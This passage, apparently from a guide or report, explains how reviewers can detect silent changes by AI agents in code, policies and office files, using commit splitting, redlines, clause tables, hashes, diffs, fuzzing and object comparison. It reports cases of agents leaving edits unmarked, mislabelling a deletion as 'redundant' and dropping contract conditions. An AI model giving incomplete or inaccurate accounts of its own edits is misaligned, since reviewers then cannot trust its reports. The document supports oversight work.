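The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Only the difference in false alarms had a *p*-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the tangled version objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Reviewers of the split version opened related files more often, which may be why they made fewer such mistakes. But the false-alarm result is only suggestive, because it is based on a difference of five comments and the researchers ran several tests without correcting for their number. The two groups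 understood the purpose of the change equally well.

With 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on defects in either direction. An earlier study by Tao and Kim gave more support to splitting changes. According to di Biase and colleagues' summary, students in that study did better on review tasks when they saw a change in separate parts, and they took about the same time.

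Neither result contradicts the 21 minutes in the billing example. The participants reviewed about 100 lines in 13 or 14 minutes, which is close to the assumed 400 lines an hour, but they had to review all of the code whichever version they got. Nobody told them that a program had already checked part of it. A 100-line change is also short enough to keep in mind, and di Biase and colleagues suggest that tangling might do more harm in larger changes, or to people who review many changes a day. For now, a team that splits its changes but still reads every line shouldn't expect to catch more defects. The better reason to split changes is that a program can then check most of the lines in place of a reviewer.

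### Can an agent split its own work?

The simplest way to get three commits is to tell the agent to commit after each step. This works less well when the agent changes approach halfway, because the history then includes its abandoned edits. Alternatively, the agent can finish the work first and then split the patch into commits.

*AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested this on 800 cases from ten Python projects. Each case combined two to eight consecutive commits by one developer into a single patch, which an agent had to split back into commits. The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the agent's grouping matches the developer's and around 0 if it is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.46, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.29, and a simple rule of one commit per file scored 0.34. The agents' typical mistake was to group unrelated edits because they were in the same file.

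The scores understate the agents' ability, because two good programmers may well divide the same patch differently. Lin and colleagues also undid one commit at a time and recorded which tests failed. In a good split, each failure should be tied to only one commit. In the 151 cases where they could compare results, this was true of 91.7% of the failures for GPT-5.4's commits and 92.2% for the developers'. GPT-5.4's splits are therefore good enough to use as drafts that a person will look over.

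Some edits are hard to separate because they look so alike. *Atomizer* (2026), a paper on a tool for splitting commits, describes a case where one edit corrects a variable's type and another replaces a call to `getspnam` with `getpwnam`. Both are small fixes in connected code, so a tool that groups edits by their connections puts them together, even though the fixes are unrelated. Separating moved text from other edits should be easier, since a program can search for identical blocks.

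Splitting a finished patch also gives the agent no new chance to introduce a silent change, as long as it assigns existing edits to commits without writing them out again. A program can confirm that the commits, applied in order, produce exactly the same files as the original patch. This check is worth running because Kimi left out some edits or assigned them twice in 250 of the 800 cases.

### Edits that have to stay together

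A strict rule of one purpose per commit can leave the program broken partway through. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, give a simplified example in which a program changes where it stores its data:

```
-BACKENDS = {"local": LocalStore}
+BACKENDS = {"sqlite": SqliteStore}

-DEFAULT_BACKEND = "local"
+DEFAULT_BACKEND = "sqlite"
```

The program looks up the default in the list of backends when it starts. If these edits are in separate commits, the version between them looks for an entry that does not exist, whichever edit comes first. (A programmer could add the new entry, switch the default and then delete the old entry, but three commits seems excessive for two lines.)

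A broken intermediate version matters even if nobody releases it. When a fault appears later, programmers often search for its origin with `git bisect`, a command that tests a version halfway through the history, then halfway through the half that must contain the fault, and so on. It needs only about three tests to search eight commits, but each version it tests has to run. The Linux kernel's guidelines require every patch in a series to leave the kernel able to build and run.

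Jiang and colleagues used four existing methods to split 131 patches by Claude Opus 4.6 into commits. Between 20.6% and 37.4% of the resulting histories contained at least one version that did not run. Their system, RucTangle, checks that the program runs after each commit. If it doesn't, the system reorders the commits, then has the agent regroup the edits, and finally merges neighboring commits until the program runs. All 131 of its histories ran at every step, and the median history had eight commits. Running is a low standard, because it requires only that the tests load, not that they pass.

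These histories helped most of the models tested to repair faulty patches. When Jiang and colleagues gave six models the histories and the commit that `git bisect` had identified, four repaired more patches, one repaired the same number and one repaired slightly fewer. The largest gain in repair rate was from 29.3% to 36.0%. The researchers did not test whether the histories help human reviewers.

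But commit messages can also do harm. One agent had deleted line breaks that a program's help text needed, and the message written during the split called them "redundant". A model trying to repair the fault found the deletion and repeatedly proposed reversing it, but kept returning to the message and ran out of steps without changing anything. A person could be misled in the same way, which is another reason to check a "move only" label with a program.

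The more serious objection to strict separation is that some fixes need restructuring. In about half of the agent patches that contained a tangled refactoring (398 of 791), the human developer had also refactored something to solve the same issue. The agent can often put the necessary restructuring first, in its own commit, but not always. If the three rounding calculations in the earlier billing example give different results, combining them into one changes some customers' bills, however the agent arranges its commits. The agent should label that restructuring as a change in behavior. Where mixing is unavoidable, Horikawa and colleagues recommend that the review screen show behavior changes and restructuring in separate groups.

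Small changes are usually better kept in one commit. Someone reviewing a ten-line fix with one renamed variable gains nothing from a second commit, and too much splitting creates work. When Jiang and colleagues put every block of changed lines in its own commit, they got about 30 commits per patch, and these histories failed to run more often than any others. Splitting off a move or rename makes sense when it is too long for anyone to want to read and a program can check it.

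Teams that squash their pull requests will lose the separate commits for the move and the change in behavior when they accept the pull request. The reviewer will already have benefited from the separation, but someone who traces a wrong late fee to the squashed commit a year later will have to search all 2,000 lines. Putting the move in its own pull request avoids this.

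## Showing changes in policies, contracts and other prose

A team that keeps its code in Git can have an agent put each kind of change in its own commit. People usually email policies and contracts as Word files, and those responsible for these documents may never have seen a diff, but they still need to know what an agent changed.

### Comparing words instead of lines

Line diffs suit code because programmers write short lines that each do one thing. Prose files often store each paragraph as a single long line. If someone changes one word in a 150-word paragraph, a line diff shows 150 words deleted and 150 inserted. Breaking the lines at a fixed width doesn't help much, because an extra word near the top can push words onto the next line all the way down the paragraph, and the diff then marks all of those lines.

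Lawyers use a redline, a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion against an earlier version. Roughly speaking, a program makes one by finding the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both versions. It leaves those words unmarked, strikes through the rest of the old text and underlines the rest of the new. Replacing one word in a long paragraph therefore marks only the old word and its replacement.

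Moved text causes the same problem as in a line diff. If two clauses swap places, only one can belong to the series of matched text, so the program marks the other twice, as a deletion and as an insertion.

### Five rules about equipment

Suppose a company has these rules:

1. Employees must report a lost laptop within 24 hours.
2. Staff who leave must return all equipment within 30 days.
3. Employees may not install software without approval, except for security updates.
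4. The IT help desk keeps a register of all equipment.
5. The cost of lost equipment falls on the employee's department.

An agent has to put them in a more logical order and make them easier to read without changing what they require. It returns this:

1. The IT help desk keeps a register of all equipment.
2. Employees should report a lost laptop within 24 hours.
3. Employees may not install software without approval.
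4. The employee's department pays for lost equipment.
5. Staff who leave must return all equipment within one month.

The new version reads well, and nothing in it looks wrong. Here is a redline, with deletions in square brackets, insertions in braces, and the clause numbers left out:

```
{+The IT help desk keeps a register of all equipment.+}
Employees [-must-] {+should+} report a lost laptop within 24 hours.
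[-Staff who leave must return all equipment within 30 days.-]
Employees may not install software without approval[-, except for security updates-].
[-The IT help desk keeps a register of all equipment.-]
The [-cost of lost equipment falls on the-] employee's department {+pays for lost equipment+}.
{+Staff who leave must return all equipment within one month.+}
```

The weakened duty and the missing exception are fairly easy to find, but the new deadline is harder to find because the program marks the entire moved clause in both its old and new positions. In a long policy those positions could be pages apart, which is how the reviewer at Sketch missed a changed word. Of the 57 words the redline marks, 36 were moved but not changed.

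A table that matches each old clause to its new place is easier to use:

| Old clause | New clause | Difference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | "must" became "should" | Changed |
| 2 | 5 | "30 days" became "one month" | Changed |
| 3 | 3 | The exception for security updates is gone | Changed |
| 4 | 1 | None | Copied |
| 5 | 4 | New wording, but the same department pays | Reworded |

A program can do most of this work by matching clauses by the words they share, labeling the identical ones as copied, and comparing the wording within each remaining pair. That leaves 21 marked words instead of 57. The company could get the same result by having the agent save the reordered policy before editing the wording, so that a redline between the saved and final versions contains no moves.

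Someone still has to decide which clauses are only reworded. An agent would probably label the new deadline as reworded, since "30 days" and "one month" sound alike. But in a non-leap year, an employee who leaves on January 31 has until March 2 to return a laptop under the old rule, and normally only until February 28 under the new one. An employee who leaves on July 1 gains a day. The policy's owner should decide whether this matters, so the agent's label should count as a suggestion.

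### Tracked changes and computed comparisons

A redline can come from the agent recording its own edits as tracked changes, or from separate software comparing the old file with the new one.

When a person types with Track Changes on, Word marks each change in the file. An assistant that works through Word can use the same feature, but an agent that edits the file with a script has to write the marks itself and may leave one out. It might mark four edits, then retype a clause about software and drop its exception without marking the change. The reviewer would see the four marked edits, and the rest of the page would look unchanged.

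A comparison program ignores these marks and compares the words in both files, so it can reveal edits that the agent failed to mark. It needs an untouched copy of the old version, which should come from the document's owner because an agent could pick the wrong draft or one it had already edited. The program can also check whether the tracked changes are complete. Rejecting all of them should restore the original text, so any remaining difference is an unmarked edit.

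Tracked changes still have advantages over comparing the original with the final version. A reviewer can accept or reject them one at a time, and the agent can attach a comment explaining each one. Unlike a comparison, they also show who changed what when three people and an agent have worked on a file. For a contract, it makes sense to have the agent track its edits and have separate software check that it marked them all.

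### When lawyers leave a change unmarked

Lawyers often exchange drafts, so their profession has dealt with unmarked changes for decades. Under the Seventh Circuit's standards of conduct, published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, lawyers commit to identifying changes from earlier drafts in the new draft itself or pointing them out explicitly.

*State Bar of California COPRAC Formal Opinion 2013-189*, a committee's advisory opinion reproduced by Ezel, considers what happens when a redline omits a change. In its hypothetical case, a buyer will pay $5 million for a company, including $2 million for the seller's promise not to compete. If the seller breaks the promise, the buyer can recover only the amount allocated to the promise. The seller's lawyer cuts that amount to $1, which makes the promise worthless. The lawyer isn't trying to hide the change, but the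 redline sent to the buyer's lawyer doesn't show it.

The committee found nothing unethical up to that point, but said that once the lawyer discovers the defect, keeping quiet might be deceit, active concealment or fraud, depending on the circumstances. The opinion is not binding, and California has since revised its rules of conduct. It is still the closest match here to a contract that an agent has silently altered, because the sender means no harm and doesn't know that the other side is missing something. A sender whose agent made the change knows even less than the lawyer did, and can find out only by running a comparison before sending the draft.

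Courts have treated deliberate concealment more severely. In one case, the retailer Dayton-Hudson offered John Hand, a lawyer it had dismissed, $38,000 to give up any claims against it. Hand prepared a release modeled on the company's, but added an exception for claims of age discrimination and breach of contract. The company's representative signed it without noticing the exception. The Sixth Circuit (1985) found that Hand had committed fraud by not mentioning the changes and upheld a ruling that removed the exception.

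*Landlord Not Entitled to Reformation of a Lease* (New York Appellate Digest, 2015) describes a tenant who deleted a cap on how much the landlord would pay toward alterations. The landlord signed without reading the final version, and the alterations cost nearly a year's rent. The court refused to restore the cap because an experienced business could not rely on the absence of highlighting in a four-page document with the change on page one.

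A California appeal had the opposite outcome. According to the law firm Porter Simon, one side circulated a "final lease" at least four times and then substituted an altered version, and the court excused the other side for not noticing. The outcomes seem to depend on how deceptive the sender was and how easily the recipient could have found the change. None of these disputes involved AI. If a company's agent altered a lease by mistake, the company would not have intended to deceive anyone, which might make fraud harder for the recipient to prove. The recipient therefore has good reason to compare the drafts too.

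Quimbee's *Lawyer Disciplinary Board v. Veneri* describes an edit in a West Virginia lawyer's office that looks more like a mistake an agent could easily make. The lawyer's son thought that a divorce order named the wrong employee plan and asked a secretary to correct it. The secretary forgot to notify the wife's lawyer, who unknowingly filed the altered order. The two plans turned out to be separate. A redline would have let the wife's lawyer question the change before filing.

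### Restating a law without amending it

Congress often needs to reorganize old laws while keeping their effect. The United States Code arranges the general and permanent federal laws into 54 titles by subject. Some titles are only editorial compilations, so if their wording differs from the original statute, the original prevails. Others are "positive law", which means Congress has enacted the title itself and repealed the statutes it replaced.

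According to its *Positive Law Codification*, the Office of the Law Revision Counsel prepares such a title by restating the existing law in a better order and more consistent wording, aiming to leave the meaning and effect unchanged. The Office's legal mandate requires any amendments that remove imperfections to be "separately stated". California gives its Legislative Counsel a similar task, described in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* as "restatement without substantive change".

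Each federal bill comes with two tables. The disposition table lists the old sections in their original order and shows what happens to each. The Office's 2026 slides, also titled *Positive Law Codification*, list the main outcomes, including restated, repealed as obsolete, repealed as unnecessary, and omitted but not repealed. The source credit table lists the new sections in order and traces each provision to an old section and its underlying law. Revision notes explain wording changes where needed.

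An agent that reorganizes a policy can produce both tables. Readers can check the table in the old order for rules that were dropped and the table in the new order for rules that were added.

The Office's method leaves some doubt about meaning because it also resolves inconsistencies and clarifies ambiguities. A person who benefited from one reading of an ambiguous section loses something when the new text adopts the other. The Office consults agencies, congressional committees and outside experts, and holds a formal comment period, partly to catch such cases. The work is slow, and only 27 of the 54 titles, making up about a quarter of the Code, are positive law.

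Congress had learned to be careful from an earlier attempt. In 1874 it restated federal law in the Revised Statutes and repealed the originals, but the new text contained numerous errors. When Congress adopted the first United States Code in 1926, it left the original laws in force because the Senate had objected to repealing them. Roy Fitzgerald, who chaired the House committee responsible, urged readers, "Scrutinize it. Test it," and asked them to report any mistakes while the original laws still applied.

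A company could take the same precaution after an agent rewrites a policy, by announcing that the old wording applies for the first six months wherever the two versions conflict. If the agent had changed "must" to "should" in the rule about reporting lost laptops, employees would still have to report them, and the compliance officer could correct the new text before the six months ended.

### Comparative prints in the House

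When Congress intends to change a law, its members need to see the change in context. Bills often amend laws through instructions such as "strike '30 days' and insert '60 days'", which mean little to a reader who doesn't have the law at hand.

Under the Ramseyer rule of the U.S. House of Representatives, a committee that reports a bill amending a statute must include a comparative print, which shows the statute with the proposed changes marked (*Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). Budget Counsel's *Clause 12 of Rule XXI* describes the marks as strikethrough for repeals and italics for additions. Another rule, quoted in *Comparative Prints* (2018), took effect at the end of 2017 and requires a searchable electronic version of the print on a public website before the House considers such a bill.

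The House also had to specify which versions to compare. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deschler's Precedents*, a 1961 change required a committee that had amended a bill to show the effect of its amended version rather than that of the bill as introduced. Agents create the same problem when they produce several drafts. If someone compares the original with the agent's second draft and the company then publishes the fourth, the redline omits the last two rounds of edits.

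Software now makes some of these comparisons, and the House doesn't treat the results as authoritative. One example, the House Rules Committee Democrats' *Comparative Print*, carries a notice that nobody has reviewed it for accuracy. A comparison program is much less likely than a language model to invent a word, but it can misread formatting or match the wrong passages, so anyone who doubts a result should check the two files themselves.

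The House used a clause-by-clause table when it reorganized its own rules. Each row of the table, which is on the House Rules Committee Democrats' website, contains the new text, the old text and the reason for any difference. The old rule gave the Speaker control of certain rooms "until further order". The new one omits the phrase, and the reason given in the last column is that it was superfluous. An agent might well delete those words for the same reason, and without that column, a member who thought they had a purpose might never have known to object.

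### Why Wikipedia restricted rewriting

English Wikipedia keeps an unusually complete public history of each article's edits, and readers can compare any two versions. Its editors nevertheless restricted what people may do with language models.

Until March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models only barred people from using them to create new articles from scratch. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* dates the stricter version to March 20, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that it had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. It prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite article content, on the grounds that the resulting text often violates several of the site's core policies. (German-language Wikipedia had adopted a broader ban in February, according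 to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.)

The guideline has exceptions for translation and light editing. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the version from a week later, which lets editors use a model to suggest "basic copyedits to their own writing" if a person reviews them and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that models can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so the cited sources no longer support the text.

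Wikipedia's information page on large language models permits only changes such as fixing spelling, punctuation and the occasional overlong sentence. Even these need human review, because a sentence may be long for a reason the model has no access to. The operations team in the earlier example had the same problem with the insurer's "must". The permission also covers only a person's own writing, so it doesn't apply when an agent edits text that someone else wrote.

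Wikipedia's ban is some evidence that a good record is not enough. Wikipedia editors can see which words changed, but they still have to open the cited source to learn whether it supports the new sentence. 404 Media quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming editors. A company is in a better position because it can limit how much its agents rewrite and assign someone to check the changes, whereas almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Much of Wikipedia's concern was also about new material with invented facts or references, so the ban wasn't a judgment on careful editing of existing text.

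### When a redline has too many marks to read

People who work with long documents often object, rightly, that a redline becomes unreadable after a heavy edit. Agents make the problem worse. When models revised the student essays, a redline would have marked much of the text, even where the models were told only to fix the grammar. A reviewer faced with pages of struck-out sentences will probably give up and read the clean version, which looks fine.

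The lawyer Thomas Spahn faced this problem when Illinois replaced its rules of professional conduct in 2010. He thought a rule-by-rule list of changes was not useful guidance, since some of the new wording did not change the substance. Too much detail could obscure the significant changes, and too little could leave lawyers puzzled.

One remedy is to have the agent change less. If the task was to update two deadlines and the redline is full of marks, the reviewer can reject the draft without reading it and ask for a narrower edit. An ordinary redline is best for a document that has kept its order and most of its wording. A clause table is better after a reorganization or a merge, because it gives a short comparison for each clause without the marks for moved text.

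If the owner wants the whole document in plain English, almost every word will change, so a redline is of little use. The agent should instead supply a clean text and a list of every intended change in substance. The House Rules Committee does something similar when it revises a bill after another committee has finished with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Committee Adjustment in the Modern House* explains that the Rules Committee uses particular language to tell members how large the changes are and how much they matter for policy.

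Such a list has the same weakness as tracked changes, because the agent can list only the changes it detects. In the equipment policy, it might list the new order and the simpler wording but omit the lost exception. Someone who knows the rules therefore has to compare the old and new versions of each binding clause, and a clause table makes that practical. Introductions and background sections rarely need this comparison.

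Readers and reviewers may also need different documents. In June 2026 the State Bar of California published *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) in both clean and redline form. Employees looking up how to report a lost laptop should get the clean policy, while the compliance officer who has to approve it should also get the redline.

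## Checking that nothing else changed

A compliance officer can read a redline of five rules in a minute, but an agent can change hundreds of files in one job. Most of the content in those files should keep the same wording or at least the same behavior, so programs have to do much of the checking. Comparing text takes the least effort and shows reliably whether the wording changed, but little else. Running the code takes more effort and can reveal a change in behavior, but can rarely rule one out.

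### Fingerprints for text that should be identical

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and changing even one letter almost certainly produces a different one. Git already stores a hash of 40 hexadecimal digits for each version of a file, and its `--full-index` option prints the full hashes from before and after a change. If the two hashes match, a reviewer can treat the file as unchanged without reading it.

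The same method works for single clauses. Before an agent reorganizes the security policy, a program hashes every clause that the agent has to copy exactly. Afterward, the program looks for those hashes in the new version. If the agent changed "must" to "should" in the laptop rule, the original clause's hash will be missing, no matter where the agent moved the rule. The check takes a fraction of a second, and the compliance officer reads only the clauses that have no match.

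Changing even one character changes a clause's hash, so if the agent replaces straight quotation marks with curly ones, every clause that contains a quotation fails the check. The program can remove such differences before hashing, as the parsers in DELEGATE-52 did, but someone has to decide which differences are harmless. The agent can also weaken a clause without changing its text, by putting it under the heading "Rules that applied before 2025" or adding a sentence elsewhere that lets managers waive it. The check should therefore list new text as well as missing text.

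### Diffs that recognize a moved block

Git can also find moved blocks inside an ordinary diff, which would have helped at Sketch. The `--color-moved` option, which is off by default, gives a separate color to lines that disappear from one place and reappear in another. In the standard "zebra" mode, neighboring blocks get alternating colors so the reviewer can see where each one ends. The block at Sketch would have had the color for moved text, except for the `continue` line in the middle, which would have been ordinary green.

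The choice of mode matters. Git's "plain" mode marks as moved any added line that also appears among the deleted lines, according to its documentation (*diff-options.adoc*). Suppose the agent moved two loops, and the second had always contained a `continue` with the same indentation. Plain mode would color the wrong `continue` as moved, because an identical line appears among the deletions.

Zebra mode marks only blocks with at least 20 letters and digits. A line containing only `continue` has eight, so it stays green unless the lines after it also match. According to *diff*, the commit message that introduced this limit, the limit keeps Git from marking isolated lines such as closing braces. The older rule counted adjacent lines, and could color a block in its old position but not in its new one. The limit causes some false alarms, because a short line that moved by itself looks new.

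Indentation needs care too. Take this loop in Python, where indentation determines which lines the loop repeats:

```
for invoice in overdue:
    add_fee(invoice)
    send_notice(invoice)
```

If an agent moves the loop into a function, every line gains four spaces and Git no longer recognizes the block as moved. Telling Git to ignore all spaces solves this, but it would also hide a real error in which the loop's last line is level with `for` and the program sends a notice only for the last invoice. The `allow-indentation-change` setting is safer because it accepts a block only if the spacing changed in the same way on every line.

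Git's option for detecting moved text compares whole lines, so renaming a function can break a moved block into fragments. This is another reason to move and rename in separate commits. Like any line diff, the option also works poorly on prose that stores each paragraph as one line.

### Comparing structure instead of text

When an agent runs an automatic formatter over a project, it may change nearly every line without changing the program. Comparing syntax trees from before and after shows whether the program is still the same. A syntax tree is the structure a computer builds from code before running it, with a loop as one node and the steps inside it as branches. The tree leaves out comments and any spacing that has no effect. Python includes a module that builds these trees, so a script of a few lines can compare two versions of a file.

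`break` and `continue` are different nodes, so this comparison would have caught the error at Sketch even if the agent had reformatted the block. It would miss an altered comment, which can mislead the next person or model that reads the code. To check a rename, a program can apply the same rename to the old version and then compare the trees.

Refactoring detectors, like those used to produce the figures on tangled changes, compare two versions of a program and label the restructurings they recognize, such as a renamed method. The labels help a reviewer sort a large diff, but they are weak evidence that the restructuring was correct. For example, one detector labeled an overwritten file as a moved class.

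Even when an edit is meant to change the code's structure, a program can check for features that should normally remain. *REFINE* (2026) reports such checks on 450 refactorings each from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.8. Depending on the model, 86% to 94% preserved the signatures of public methods (the names and inputs that other code relies on), and 86% to 90% preserved the conditional statements. A failed check is often harmless, because a good refactoring may merge two conditions into one. But it is worth asking why a public method has disappeared, since code in another project may call it.

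### What existing tests can show

Tests are the usual check on behavior. They should run on the old version first, to distinguish new failures from existing ones. A new failure usually means the behavior changed. A clean run is weaker evidence that it stayed the same, and *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, advises reviewers to treat a clean run as evidence about the tested behavior only.

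Current agents still change behavior fairly often. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked six models to speed up 60 programs or parts of programs without changing what users or other code could observe. Each model tried each task three times. Hidden checks compared the outputs, errors and other visible results of the new and original versions, and 774 of the 1,080 attempts matched on every check. The share of attempts that matched ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 80% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 79%.

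Agents preserved the code's behavior in 86.5% of attempts to improve it in its original language, but in only 32.6% of attempts to rewrite a whole package in another language. Even in the original language, roughly one attempt in seven changed something observable. Speeding up a program probably involves bolder edits than tidying it, so simple refactoring may change behavior less often.

Some failures were tiny. One agent's rewrite of Python code for handling network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks but broke some obscure rules about subnet masks, which a team with fewer tests could easily have missed. Comparing outputs also doesn't reveal lost speed. Of the 774 attempts that preserved behavior, 208 ran slower than the original, including an image parser that was about thirty times slower.

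### Running both versions on the same inputs

Differential fuzzing reduces reliance on tests that somebody thought to write. A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, runs the old and new code on each one, and compares the outputs. The old code provides the expected output, much as the original document does in a round-trip test.

In February 2026, Dristi and Dwyer used this method in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* on short Python programs from three sets of programming problems. They asked six models to simplify each program and, separately, to make it faster, with instructions to return the code unchanged if they could not alter it safely. This produced 4,368 refactorings, and 3,538 remained after the researchers removed those that timed out or failed to compile. They ran 2,000 inputs on each single function and 1,000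 on each complete program, and counted a refactoring as not equivalent if any output differed.

| Problem set | Refactorings analyzed | Not equivalent | Not equivalent, but passed the existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 |
| Total | 3,538 | 933 (26%) | 202 |

The share of refactorings that were not equivalent to the original code ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral. Most of these models were old even in February, so the *FrontierRefactor* results are a better guide to what an agent does now. The existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty refactorings, or 22%. This finding should hold up better because it depends more on the tests than on the models. APPS had about 21 tests per problem and MBPP only three, yet both sets of tests missed nearly the same share of faulty refactorings.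 Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests exercise the same parts of the code.

A reviewer usually knows that the tests passed and wants to know the risk that the code is still faulty. If all 2,605 equivalent refactorings passed their tests, then 2,807 passed in total, and 202 of those (about 7%) were faulty. For a function that calculates late fees, that risk easily justifies a minute of computer time.

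### Why 2,000 matching outputs are not a proof

Suppose the old and new versions give different results for a fraction *p* of all possible inputs. If the fuzzer picks *n* inputs at random, the chance that it misses every one of them is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A test with 2,000 inputs will almost certainly catch a difference that affects one input in 100. It will miss a difference that affects one in 1,000 about 14% of the time, and one that affects one in 10,000 about 82% of the time. Good fuzzers do better because they favor inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they can still miss cases they rarely generate, and customers may run into those cases often.

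The method used to take a lot of work because someone had to describe what a valid input looks like. The same researchers, Dristi and Dwyer, automate this step in *DIFUZZI* (2026). Their tool has a language model write a small program that turns random bytes into valid inputs. For a search function, the program might produce a sorted list and a number that is sometimes in the list. The tool tries the program on 100 random byte sequences and sends any errors back to the model to fix. It then runs both versions of the code on the generated inputs until it has tried 1,000 different ones or 60 seconds have passed.

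It takes even less effort to show a model the diff and ask whether the behavior changed. In *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026), Dristi and Dwyer compared their tool, DIFUZZI, with three models asked this question, although they gave the models both complete programs rather than a diff. All did well when the two programs differed by a single planted edit. When someone had written the second program independently, DIFUZZI detected 92% of the pairs that behaved differently, Kimi K2.5 82%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 75% and Qwen 2.5 Coder 51%. Every difference DIFUZZI reports comes with an input that a person can run to confirm it. Only 11% of the inputs Qwen gave as evidence for those pairs produced different outputs.

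The remaining 8% got past DIFUZZI even though its inputs reached nearly all the branches in the original programs. DIFUZZI compares only returned values and printed text, so it misses errors in what a program writes to a file. If both versions fail on an input, it counts that as agreement, even if they fail in different ways. It is also designed to generate only valid inputs, and just 8 of about 459,000 made an original program fail. So it would rarely detect a change in how code handles bad input or failed requests, which is where the error at Sketch was. A team that cares about error handling has to simulate the failures itself.

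### Where a proof is practical

Some tools can check all inputs at once. Suppose an agent rewrites one line of the billing program:

```
old:  fee = 25 if days > 30 else 0
new:  fee = 25 if days >= 30 else 0
```

Symbolic execution treats `days` as an unknown, works out the conditions for each result, and uses a solver to look for a value that makes the two lines give different results. Here the solver finds 30. If the agent corrects the line, the solver can prove that the two lines agree for every possible number of days. CrossHair, a tool for Python, uses this technique to look for differences between two functions.

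No method can determine for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, as Wang and colleagues note in *FrontierRefactor*. Dristi and Dwyer say that formal proofs of equivalence don't scale. Loops, large data structures and calls to other services quickly create too many possibilities to check. A proof is realistic for a short calculation with simple inputs, such as a fee, a tax or a rule about who may open a file. (Chip designers also routinely prove that two versions of a circuit are equivalent.) For most other refactorings, tests and fuzzing are the practical limit.

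### Office files have contents that nobody sees

An agent can make the requested edit perfectly and still damage parts of a spreadsheet or slide deck beyond its visible text, such as formulas, hidden sheets or the data behind charts. *The Last Mile Is the File* measures this with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 editing tasks for spreadsheets, presentations and documents. Each task specifies what has to change, including any linked charts or conclusions, and what has to stay the same. An output passes only if it meets every requirement.

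The researchers tested three commercial agents and froze the results on September 26, 2026. Each easy task involves one small edit to one file, while each hard task involves a linked spreadsheet, presentation and document.

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

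Codex made the requested edit correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but failed eight of them because a hidden worksheet had become visible. That might be trivial, or it might show a client a list of salaries. On the medium tasks, Codex got every requested change right in 49 outputs, but five of these failed because something else had changed. WorkBuddy got every requested change right in 45 outputs, and eight of these failed for the same reason.

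Two of WorkBuddy's failures would be especially hard to notice by looking at the finished file. In one spreadsheet, according to WorkBuddy's operator, the agent replaced an AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. The displayed numbers were correct, but the cell no longer updated when the source data changed. In another task, the agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as instructed, but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice.

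The zeros on the hard tasks are weaker evidence about preservation, because none of the outputs got all the requested changes right either. The automatic checker was also sometimes too strict. It rejected one chart for containing the exact approved figure when the reference answer was rounded, and a note for lacking a particular phrase. No human independently reviewed the outputs, and the rules on retries differed between agents, so the table is not a fair ranking.

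The benchmark does show why a single quality score is a bad way to check for silent changes. To test the checker, the researchers took correct solutions to the 50 easy tasks and made one unrelated change in each. The checker rejected all the altered files, but they still scored 90 out of 100 on average. A manager who saw only the score would probably have accepted them.

### Comparing objects instead of pages

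To find such changes, a program has to compare the objects in a file one by one, and it first has to know which old object corresponds to which new one. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, describe a slide editor that does this with permanent identifiers. Every slide, text box and picture gets an ID when the editor imports the deck. An object that survives the edit keeps its ID even if its text, color and position all change. A program can then list the agent's edits in a few steps:

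1. It pairs objects that have the same ID. If that fails, it tries a unique layer name, then the text, then the type and order of the objects.
2. It labels an ID that occurs only in the new deck as added, and one that occurs only in the old deck as removed.
3. It compares the text, font, size, position, color and other properties of each pair, and labels any pair that differs as modified.
4. It adds separate entries for objects that changed order, because two identical paired objects would otherwise show no change.

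In ACE, a model uses the list to judge whether the agent followed its instructions, but a human reviewer could use it too. A policy could have permanent clause numbers for the same purpose. If the rule about returning equipment is always EQ-2, a program can compare its old and new wording even if the rule has moved, without guessing from the text which clauses match.

Some of ACE's settings suit slides but would be risky elsewhere. It ignores differences of up to 1% in sizes and positions, which nobody would see on a slide, but a 1% error in an amount would be unacceptable in a ledger. It also stops after 200 entries, so the list for a heavily edited deck may be incomplete. When a slide is unchanged, the list doesn't show whether the agent forgot it or it needed no change, so Jang and colleagues also give the judge a summary of the original deck. The method also depends on the IDs surviving.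 If an agent deletes a clause and types it out again, it creates a new object, and the list shows one removal and one addition, which looks alarming but is accurate.

### When the next agent builds on the result

A change that these checks miss carries over into the next job. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, studied the consequences with a method called CodeThread. They removed the contents of some functions from real software projects, had an agent write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. An agent using the same model then attempted a second task, once on the agent-written version and once on the human original.

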